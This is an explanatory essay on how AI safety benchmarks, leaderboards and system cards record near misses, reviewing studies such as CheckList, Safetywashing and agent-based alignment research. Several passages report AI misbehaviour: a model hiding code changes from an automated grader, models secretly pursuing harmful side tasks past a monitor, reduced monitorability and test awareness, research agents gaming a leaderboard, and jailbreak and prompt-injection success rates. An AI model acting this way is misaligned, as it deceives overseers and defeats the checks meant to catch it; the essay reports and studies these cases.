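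AI safety researchers have a much shorter history of accidents to guide them than airlines do. If they behave like the airlines, they will study near misses that resemble a known disaster and ignore the agent that skips a lookup, because nobody has yet lost much money that way. Claims Journal reports a suggestion from the airline researchers that might help: focus on events that the industry once considered unacceptable but that have become common, as seal erosion on the shuttle's boosters had before the *Challenger* disaster.

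### A list of things to test

Research on CheckList, a method for testing language software, is more encouraging about tables. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents the method as a grid. The rows are abilities a language model needs, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three kinds of test: simple cases with a known answer, changes to the input that shouldn't affect the output, and changes that should move the output in a known direction. For example, replacing one city with another in an airline complaint shouldn't make the model rate the complaint as happier. Users write tests for each cell and record how often the model fails.

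Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people with experience in language technology to spend two hours looking for faults in a model. The model classified pairs of questions from the website Quora by whether they meant the same thing, and it was more accurate than humans on the standard benchmark. Six participants worked without help, six received a list of abilities with short descriptions, and six received the list and a tool that generated many test cases from a template.

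| Average per participant | No help | List | List and templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list accounted for most of the gain. People who had it found two and a half times as many bugs as people who didn't, while the templates added less than one bug on average. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found themselves, but a person who had written none of the tests later gave almost identical ratings.

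The extra tests were useful too. The averages work out at about four bugs for every ten tests without help and five for every ten with the list. In the Guam experiment, by contrast, the empty cells of the matrix led students to record many doubtful connections. One likely reason is that testers can see immediately from a model's answer whether a test has found something, while the students couldn't tell from the matrix that a connection was wrong.

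Six people per group is very few, although the gap in bugs found was large compared with the variation within groups. To save time, Ribeiro and colleagues also asked everyone to write only simple cases with known answers, so the experiment tested only one of the grid's three columns. The result therefore supports giving people a list of things to test, but it doesn't show that arranging the list as a table helps.

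The team behind Microsoft's commercial software for detecting positive and negative opinions had already tested it extensively, with public benchmarks and their own, when they tried the full method in a session of about five hours. They came up with roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many new bugs. They also added abilities that weren't on the list, such as recognising disappointment in "There was no AC" when a customer would have expected air conditioning, so the list didn't stop experienced people from thinking beyond it. But there was no comparison group, so five hours of any organised testing might have turned up new bugs. Ribeiro, who worked at Microsoft Research, and his colleagues also helped the team write the tests.

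CheckList narrows down where a model fails, but not why. When two questions differed in whether they said "before" or "after", such as one about eating before 10pm and one about eating after 10pm, the Quora model wrongly treated them as duplicates in 98% of test cases. That result is much more useful to an engineer than an overall accuracy figure. But CheckList is designed to test a model without looking inside it, so the engineer still has to find out whether the training data lacked such pairs or the model had learned to rely on shared words.

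It also reveals failures that don't show up in an average. Two of the opinion-detecting models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested correctly classified more than 90% of the benchmark sentences containing a negation, yet failed many simple tests of negation. A researcher who had only the benchmark score would have had little reason to study negation.

### Datasheets and 23 engineers

Documentation might direct attention in a similar way. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a dataset should answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and how others should use it. A datasheet is roughly a model card for data.

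*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems. Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students, and gave them a fictional assignment from a chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted to use its security cameras to recognise repeat offenders and eventually to detect suspicious behaviour. Participants received 171 photographs for training the system. Boyd had chosen the photographs so that 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men, which would probably make the system less accurate for everyone else.

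Boyd randomly gave 11 participants a datasheet and the other 12 none. All 23 thought aloud for about 25 minutes as they planned how to do the job, without knowing that she was interested in ethics. Seven of the 11 with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. If datasheets had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 22% of the time. The result weakly favours datasheets, but a larger experiment could easily change it.

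Boyd had also written in the datasheet that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, so readers didn't have to discover the most obvious problem. Only four of the seven raised their first concern while reading the datasheet, while two others did so when looking at the description of the assignment and one when looking at the photographs. Boyd coded the recordings herself, and it was sometimes hard to decide what counted as noticing a problem. She ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when participants in both groups may have been unusually alert to racial bias.

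The recordings give better evidence of how a document can change someone's mind. One engineer read the datasheet from the start and joked that he didn't care about much of it. He then reached a question asking whether anyone had analysed how the dataset might affect the people in the photographs, and the answer was no. "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," he said, and he began to consider matters beyond the technical task. A "no" on a form can evidently draw attention to work that hasn't been done, as an empty cell in a matrix can.

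A direct question worked even better than the datasheet. In the interviews afterwards, Boyd gradually moved towards asking whether participants had noticed any ethical or legal issues. By the end, all 12 people without a datasheet had named at least one. The only person who never named one had received a datasheet but hadn't opened it. The engineers mostly knew about the problems already but lacked a reason to bring them up during technical work.

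### Information and instructions

The list of abilities changed what people found much more than the switch to confidence intervals changed what researchers concluded. The studies measured different things, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable, but there is probably a reason for the difference. Ribeiro and colleagues gave people things to try that most wouldn't have thought of, whereas Coulson and colleagues gave them another way to look at numbers they were already interpreting, and many kept interpreting them as before.

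If that is right, a count of near misses would do more for AI safety if it came with an unanswered question. The model card for the airline agent could include the entry "20 of 184 passing runs changed a booking without checking the date", followed by "Would the agent have paid a customer who lied? Not tested." The second entry gives researchers an experiment to run and discourages readers from concluding that all ended well.

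Such questions also have drawbacks. A list directs attention to what its writer thought of. For example, the intelligence analysts' training didn't mention base rates, and few of the analysts used them. Boyd worries that people who are asked the same question at every meeting may get used to answering "no", and she suggests asking at irregular intervals. Developers could also start to train their models on whatever the list contains.

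Both studies of machine learning tools date from 2020. Language models can now write hundreds of test cases in minutes, so the templates in CheckList would probably save less effort today. Deciding what to test is still partly a human job, and the list helped most with that.

However, the people who used the list had agreed to spend two hours looking for bugs, and nobody offered them the option of working on the model's accuracy instead. Coulson and colleagues describe a bolder claim by the psychologists Paul Meehl and Gerd Gigerenzer that significance testing affects research before anyone collects data, because researchers who expect a yes-or-no answer ask whether a treatment works, when they could ask how much it helps and develop a theory that predicts the amount. This is very close to the complaint about safety leaderboards. Coulson and colleagues found the argument appealing, but as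 far as they knew, nobody had tested it.

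## What safety benchmarks, leaderboards and model cards record

Experiments involving drug trials and hurricanes can only suggest how safety researchers read a score. It is easier to check how much the scores leave out, because most of the documents that report them are public.

### The review of 210 benchmarks

For their review of safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers from a large preprint library and from conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. They looked for the word "benchmark" together with a term such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "red teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). They then classified benchmarks in batches. They stopped finding new practices after about 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure.

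| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Test only known, predefined risks | 170 | 81% |
| Use single exchanges with a model | 143 | 68% |
| Are explicit about which risks they cover | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Give a principled reason for their severity levels | 14 | 7% |

The number of severity levels in a benchmark matters most for near misses. A benchmark that gives the same score to a rude answer and to working instructions for a weapon cannot record that an answer was nearly harmful.

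A pass rate also doesn't show how often users will run into a failure. In one set of tests, Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of requests for sexual content and 85% of requests involving violence or extremism, which looks like much the same performance. But in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, sexual content makes up 5.9% of queries and violence or extremism 0.8%. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that the model didn't refuse by how common such requests are:

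- Sexual content: 0.194 × 0.0593 ≈ 1.15% of all queries
- Violence or extremism: 0.152 × 0.0079 ≈ 0.12% of all queries

By this estimate, users would get sexual content about ten times as often. The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, and Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat isn't a representative sample.

The review's percentages are less reliable than they look. The team classified papers until nothing new turned up, which is a good way to discover what kinds of practice exist but doesn't ensure that the sample represents the field. Even a random sample of 210 would have a margin of error of five or six percentage points around the 79%. Two members of the team practised on ten benchmarks and discussed their disagreements. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second person checked each classification. The team gives no figure for how often the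 coders agreed and calls its counts "indicative trends".

The categories also influenced the result. Yu and colleagues took them from engineering, where risk means the probability of an event combined with its severity, so they were bound to notice that AI benchmarks seldom measure either. The 81% figure comes from sorting 210 benchmarks by whether people were aware of a risk and whether they understood it. Of these, 170 tested well-understood risks, 33 were designed to find new forms of an anticipated risk, five covered problems that are familiar elsewhere in machine learning but neglected in safety testing, and two were designed to find unexpected risks. However, 186 of the 210 use fixed test data, which is close to the definition of a benchmark, so the 81% partly reflects the benchmark format.

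The review supports the claim that headline scores discard information about near misses. It is weaker evidence about what researchers can learn by looking further. Yu and colleagues classified benchmarks by the risks they cover, how they quantify those risks and how their scores relate to real harm, but not by whether researchers can access transcripts. They also gave unused benchmarks the same weight as those that every large developer reports.

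Benchmarks for AI agents could record much more, because an agent's run contains many steps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 of them and finds that the field concentrates on dangers from outside the agent, such as malicious users and instructions hidden in web pages, and tests less for dangers from the agent itself.

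### From the paper to the leaderboard

Leaderboards also omit results that research papers report. *METALEAD* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) started from an existing collection of leaderboard entries that covered 43 machine learning papers and contained 295 results, the best from each paper. It then recorded every result in the same papers and found 3,568, about twelve times as many.

Of the full set, 1,919 were baselines (results for older or simpler methods, given for comparison), 809 were for the method a paper proposed, and 840 were for variations on that method. The variations include ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system to see whether that part matters. Ablations are often the best evidence of why a method works in a machine learning paper, but leaderboards omit them, along with negative results.

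These were general machine learning papers, so the proportions may differ in safety research. The results missing from the leaderboards could all be found in the papers. Failed experiments that were never written up appear in neither the leaderboards nor the papers, so reforming leaderboards would not recover them.

METALEAD, by Timmer and colleagues, is a table that keeps the leaderboard format and adds a column labelling each result as a baseline, a proposed method or a variation. Readers can see from it that a variation did worse, but they have to read the paper to find out why.

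### Safety scores that follow capability

A score can also be a poor record of safety because it mostly measures something else. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the scores on the same scale.
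2. They calculated the weighted combination of those scores that best separates the models (the first principal component). It captured 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation.

If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation is

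ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models have the same order on both lists, except that the second and third swap places. Then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Identical orders give 1, and reversed orders give −1. Ren and colleagues report these values as percentages, with a positive value meaning that more capable models score as safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
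| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safety training | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
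| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. A developer could therefore improve its ETHICS score just by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They also found that intuition poorly predicted which benchmarks were vulnerable.

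"Safetywashing" argues that capability gains can't be passed off as safety progress on WMDP, since a larger model would get a worse score. That is right, but WMDP scores have a −87.5% correlation with capability, so the WMDP ranking is close to the capability ranking in reverse. Someone who already knows how capable the models are learns little from WMDP or ETHICS about how they differ in other ways.

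The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. Two common measures of calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, gave correlations of 95.5% and 20.1% on the same questions. The higher figure came from the Brier score, which adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right. When different models are compared, the score therefore mostly reflects accuracy.

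With only 26 models, many of them from the same families, a correlation like −31% could easily be due to chance. A high correlation doesn't prove that two benchmarks measure the same trait, because the developers with the most computing power may also spend the most on safety.

Later studies confirm part of the result. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then excluded eight benchmarks on which the models barely differed or the answers had formatting problems. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a leaderboard that scored only refusal would favour models that are merely overcautious.

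The two studies differ somewhat on bias. Ren and colleagues found that scores on most bias tests were largely unrelated to capability, with exceptions including one part of a benchmark called BBQ. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result that developers publish, correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The score is the same either way, but a researcher would need to know the cause to fix the error.

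Desai and colleagues also examined whether benchmarks agree because they share a topic or because they share a scoring format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared topic. When they divided formats only into tests graded by a language model and all others, a shared topic no longer predicted agreement. Two columns headed "refusal" may therefore measure rather different things.

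For AI agents, the link between safety scores and capability depends on the scoring formula. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. The share of judgements a model got right, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with its score on a standard knowledge test. For the same answers, the share of safe records it recognised as safe had a correlation of 0.16 with that test. R-Judge's official score uses a third formula, under which a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models tested.

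A second benchmark, AgentHarm, gives an agent harmful tasks and checks how many of the grading criteria for each task it meets. Wang and colleagues subtract the average share of criteria met from one to get a safety score, which doesn't include the grader's separate record of refusals. An agent that refuses therefore gets the same score as one that tries to do the harmful task and fails at every step. The safest of 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, at 0.89. The score doesn't show how much of that came from refusing and how much from incompetence. The difference matters because a more capable successor might be just as willing to do harmful tasks and better at completing them.

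Li and colleagues tested 12 models on four agent benchmarks and found that the rankings hardly agreed. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10, while four random rankings would average 0.25. Wang and colleagues point out that the benchmarks test different behaviours, so disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. But a dashboard with a single column for "agent safety" could rank models quite differently depending on which benchmark its makers chose.

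### What a dashboard cell holds

Two of the largest developers publish dashboards of their own safety results. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) covers disallowed content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicts between instructions from different sources. In the May 2025 version, a typical cell shows the share of answers that an automatic grader found acceptable. OpenAI adds a breakdown for more severe categories of disallowed content.

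One of the jailbreak scores counts only the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best on each harmful request. If a model resists 27 of 30 techniques for a given request, its average is 90%, but its score on this measure is zero because the other three succeeded. This score is much more useful than the average to someone worried about determined attackers, but the page doesn't show which three techniques worked and has no transcripts. OpenAI describes the hub as a snapshot of a subset of its tests and refers readers to its system cards for a fuller view.

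Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) instead summarises the company's system cards in running text with some charts. The entry for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, reports that attackers who hid instructions in material the model read could take control of it within 15 attempts in 7.1% of cases, down from 83.2% for the previous Haiku. It also gives separate rates of 0.2% for coding, 4.0% for using tools and 24.4% for operating a computer through its screen, so researchers can see where the problem is worst.

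The same entry describes near misses, though it doesn't call them that. Anthropic tested whether models could secretly carry out a harmful side task while doing an assigned job. When the automated monitor couldn't see the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for the larger Claude Opus 5.5. According to the summary, Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of the attempts it did make. Those caught attempts are near misses, and a table would have shown only the 6%. However, the summary omits the number of attempts and refers readers to the system card for more detail, not to transcripts.

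### Verdicts, scores and accounts of failures

The model card in the airline example had a single line for policy compliance, "criterion met". Frontier system cards from 2026 contain such verdicts, but also tables of scores and descriptions of what went wrong.

Anthropic's September 2026 summary of the Claude Sonnet 5.5 system card gives verdicts on whether the model reaches thresholds for dangerous abilities. The company treats the model as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and adds safeguards to match. It concludes that Sonnet doesn't reach the higher thresholds, because Opus 5.5 doesn't reach them and Sonnet is less capable on most tests. This is reasonable, but the summary doesn't show how close Opus came.

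One failure appears in the summary as an account and as a score, and bears on a verdict:

- **Account:** during some training exercises, Claude got a pass by concealing some of its code changes from the automatic grader.
- **Score:** testers gave Sonnet 5.5 records of these sessions and asked it to summarise the work, without asking about the hidden changes. It mentioned them 96.2% of the time.
- **Verdict:** the risk that the model causes catastrophic harm by acting in unintended ways is "low".

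The score measures how candid the model is afterwards. It could stay at 96.2% even if Claude hid changes ten times as often, and a team that worked only on raising it would get models that confess more often but don't necessarily cheat less. The verdict covers every kind of unintended behaviour, so this failure can have influenced it only slightly. Only the account would lead a researcher to ask why Claude hid the changes, and the summary doesn't include the reason or how often it happened.

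In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests that had made it less certain. Evidently, a developer's risk estimate can depend on accounts of failures as well as on scores.

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra in the same month that Anthropic published one for Sonnet 5.5. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, and that it scored 100% on one test of hacking ability and 42.4% on another. Because of this rating, OpenAI at first limited the model to defensive work such as reviewing code for weaknesses.

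The alignment results in OpenAI's system card for Astra show why scores need an explanation beside them. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card also reports that Astra's "monitorability", how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour, has decreased since Sol, and that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, limits what the alignment results can show. Fewer flags could therefore mean that Astra misbehaves less, that it behaves better when it suspects a test, or that the monitor misses more. On a dashboard, the lower count would look like progress, and readers would need the accompanying prose to learn of the other two explanations.

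System cards have moved towards this mixture recently. Anthropic's first detailed alignment assessment came with the Claude Opus 4 card in May 2025, and later that year the company published a pilot report on sabotage risk, written as an argument. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Risk Report of August 2026 goes through each type of risk and each way the harm could occur, then sets out the models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Developers also revise their cards after release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several addenda to the GPT-6 cards from autumn 2026.

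A near miss is easier to use in a safety argument than on a leaderboard, because it can be evidence against a specific claim, such as that a monitor would catch an attempt at sabotage. But the developer decides which failures to describe, and outsiders can't check whether any were left out. Outsiders can often run a benchmark themselves, and it produces a number even when the result is embarrassing.

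### Grading the companies

Some organisations grade AI companies on their safety practices, which gives developers a reason to publish information about them. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveys companies, asking for the web address of their public whistleblowing policy, among other things. When asked why it kept something private, Anthropic referred to its Transparency Hub and wrote that it expected to share more soon. A company can thus use a dashboard to respond to graders as well as to inform researchers.

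The first item in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* covers how the developer acquires its training data. Anthropic scored 1 for a passage in the Claude 4 system card that lists sources such as public web pages, paid contractors and users who had opted in. A developer earns the point by describing its methods, regardless of whether they are good.

Indexes like these probably make companies disclose more, and adding an item on near misses could lead companies to disclose those too. But if the item were scored yes or no, a company could earn the point with one well-chosen anecdote and would score no higher for publishing every near miss it had found.

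## Interviews and publication data on what researchers choose to study

An index that grades AI companies can influence what they publish, and reviewers and employers may influence researchers in a similar way. Critics of leaderboards have to show that reviewers and employers reward good scores, and that researchers choose different questions as a result. Asking safety researchers would be the obvious way to check, but no interview study or survey of them on this subject has been found. The closest available evidence is a small set of interviews with other computer scientists.

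### Eight computer scientists

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed three researchers in natural language processing, two in human-computer interaction, two in systems and privacy, and one in another field. All eight distrusted language model leaderboards but still used the rankings as a rough guide, for instance to narrow down which models to try. Seven chose models mainly on recommendations from people they knew.

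Five of the eight interviewees knew little or nothing about these leaderboards before the interview, and the interviewer showed everyone examples of different designs to start the discussion. Some of the distrust may therefore have formed during the interview.

Pressure to compare results with the best-scoring models varied by field. All three language-processing researchers said that reviewers expect this comparison, which one called "a tradition". The researchers in human-computer interaction, systems and privacy reported no such pressure. In systems and privacy, reviewers look for formal proofs and privacy guarantees. *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* (Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis, 2024) similarly criticizes computational linguistics for a "growing obsession with tables with numbers". Many safety benchmarks appear at the same conferences as language-processing research, so some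 safety researchers probably face this pressure too.

However, the pressure concerns what a paper must contain rather than its topic. Someone who studies near misses can add a table of scores to satisfy a reviewer, though this takes time and computing power. One language-processing researcher looked for gaps in what leaderboards cover, because "novel research comes from small areas they're not doing well". That is nearly the opposite of what critics would predict, although this researcher was still using leaderboards to decide where to look.

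Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight people from four fields, which is too few to represent those fields, and none of the eight came from AI safety. They recruited participants through one Canadian computer science department and personal contacts, and asked mostly about choosing models. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people about whether benchmarks help practitioners make decisions, not about how researchers choose topics.

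### How machine learning came to rely on benchmarks

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) includes interviews with senior language processing researchers who remember working without benchmarks. They describe a small community funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which did not require specific results. People judged a demonstration by whether any machine had done the same thing before. Benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as the field grew quickly. Some interviewees attribute the spread to new statistical methods, and others to the field becoming too large to coordinate through personal contacts. If the second group is right, growth may explain both the benchmarks and some of the changes that people now blame on them.

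Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews and computational analyses to trace how machine learning came to focus on ever-larger neural networks. They credit this approach with great achievements in science and technology, but argue that it held back work on explainability, ethical harms and energy use. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, they partly blame the decline of several rival methods around 2014 on benchmarks, which suit models that improve reliably with size.

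The point about explainability is the most relevant to why models fail, since a researcher who can't explain a model's behaviour can't fully explain its mistakes. But the rival methods may have fallen out of use mainly because they worked less well. A field can also settle on one method and still ask varied questions about it.

Lotfi and colleagues, who argue that benchmarks penalize unconventional work, concede that nobody can observe research that was never done. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, but accept that computing costs and the growing role of industry are partly responsible. One of their own examples counts against their argument. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a method for producing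 realistic images, didn't claim to beat existing methods, and a reviewer thought it might be too weak. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in the field.

*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces the longer history of competition through three cases: a collection of handwritten characters from the 1960s, the Common Task Framework of the 1980s, and the Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars for a better recommendation algorithm. The first case is also a good argument for benchmarks. Several laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting, and each tested only its own method. Two researchers at Bell Labs asked 50 people to write the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the results on punch cards that others could use. A method reported to be 78.4% accurate was only 19.6% accurate on the new characters.

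Highleyman called the dataset incomplete and temporary, but other laboratories adopted it as a standard, largely because it was available. If safety researchers choose benchmarks the same way, the failures they study will depend partly on which dataset someone happened to release first. However, Orr and Kang chose cases they considered turning points, so their history can't show how often a benchmark changed anyone's research question.

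Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, offers hypotheses about benchmarking but no dataset to test them. One hypothesis is that benchmarks calm disputes. Speech recognition had a poor reputation in 1969, when a leading Bell Labs scientist dismissed its "mad inventors". Benchmarks later gave funders some evidence of progress. Researchers at first resented being ranked, but soon tested their own models as often as they could, a habit the linguist Mark Liberman compared to gambling.

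Campolo also suggests that benchmarks keep attention on the current best score. When models approach the maximum, researchers build a harder test and continue as before. He grants that fast feedback motivates people and that the purpose of a benchmark is to reduce a result to one number. But if fast feedback attracts researchers, near misses are less likely to be studied, even when everyone knows about them. A researcher who adjusts a training method can have a new score within hours, but one investigating why the airline agent skipped a lookup may work for weeks without a result.

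### Counting safety papers

Publication counts show what researchers worked on. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by authors at five large AI companies and six US universities. They used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research.

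The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while most work on ethics and bias came from universities. Testing mostly took place before deployment. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to classify the papers on testing. The models classified only about 15–35% as dealing substantively with AI systems in use, with little difference between companies and universities.

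Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers to count those in eight areas they consider high-risk. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 |
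| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Model cards, audits and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together these areas account for about 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. Safety and reliability research of every kind makes up only 12% and 16%, respectively, so these areas are a sizable part of it. The true shares may be higher, because a keyword search misses papers that use other words.

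Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm from its own product. They also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, which focuses attention on the model itself rather than on how people use it. University researchers can't get the usage records they would need to study deployed systems.

Leaderboards may also influence what companies study. Companies published more papers on accuracy than on any of the other seven areas, and there are many benchmarks for hallucination. But customers also complain about false answers, so companies would have good reason to study hallucination even without a leaderboard. Separating these explanations would require comparing topics that matter equally to business and differ only in whether they have a leaderboard.

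The counts are even less informative about near misses. Strauss and colleagues didn't search for near misses, and their categories don't separate papers that explain failures from papers that count them. They also excluded system cards, where developers publish some of their most detailed accounts of what went wrong.

### Agents that work towards a score

AI research agents show more clearly what happens when someone works only towards a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, devised a training method, trained the model with it for about half an hour, and posted the result on a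 shared forum and leaderboard before trying again.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which drops more than an ordinary average when an agent neglects one of them. If an agent closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.57, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.4.

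The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. The improvement didn't generalise when agents worked towards a single benchmark, so the results depended heavily on how the score was designed. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance.

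Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky results. But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour, and starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

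This is strong evidence that a well-designed score makes a safety problem easier to solve. It also illustrates how scores determine which problems get solved, since people selected the ten failures partly because public benchmarks for them existed. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have no score to improve when a failure is new, or when it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test. A minor failure that could become dangerous in a more capable model is very close to a near miss. Chen and colleagues suggest software that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a test, but someone would still have to find the examples.

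The agents could also succeed without learning why a model failed. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which reduced the problem but doesn't explain why the model gave in to users.

This uniformity resembles the monoculture that Koch and Peterson describe, though the score may not have caused it. All the agents ran on the same model and read the same survey of earlier research. The human ideas were no more original, at least according to a language model that rated novelty. It gave the agents' winning methods 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, and the human ideas 36 and 41. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods, the winning methods' ratings rose to 64 and 66, and these methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the open-ended conversations, the novel method was much better for power seeking and worse for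 sycophancy.

### Choosing between proposals

Judgments about which failures deserve attention are much harder to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to score them by asking ten safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers rated proposals alone, discussed them in pairs and then revised their ratings. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's only 53% of the time, little better than chance.

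The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would agree with its answers 77% of the time. Most of the improvement in agreement came from selecting which comparisons to include. After the discussions, agreement was 49% across all comparisons and 68% where a researcher felt strongly confident. Agreement for confident judgements made before the discussions was 59%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that a confident researcher had rated at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This makes the test more reliable, but it leaves out close calls and probably many unusual proposals that divided people.

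In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Models also tended to favour whichever proposal best answered the question they had seen, even though they were instructed not to focus on that. So agents could beat experts at improving a given score, but models were worse than experts at judging what to work on. The second comparison is less reliable because the "right" answers are opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which was more useful.

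The initial 53% complicates both sides of the argument about leaderboards. If scores had given safety researchers a common agenda, one might expect them to agree more about which proposals are good. But disagreement could also make a score more attractive to reviewers who need a way to decide.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to supervise, so AI agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that nobody notices. A cautious company would then assign agents mainly to failures that have good benchmarks. The share of safety research aimed at improving benchmark scores would grow even if no human researcher changed topic, although people might have more time for other problems.

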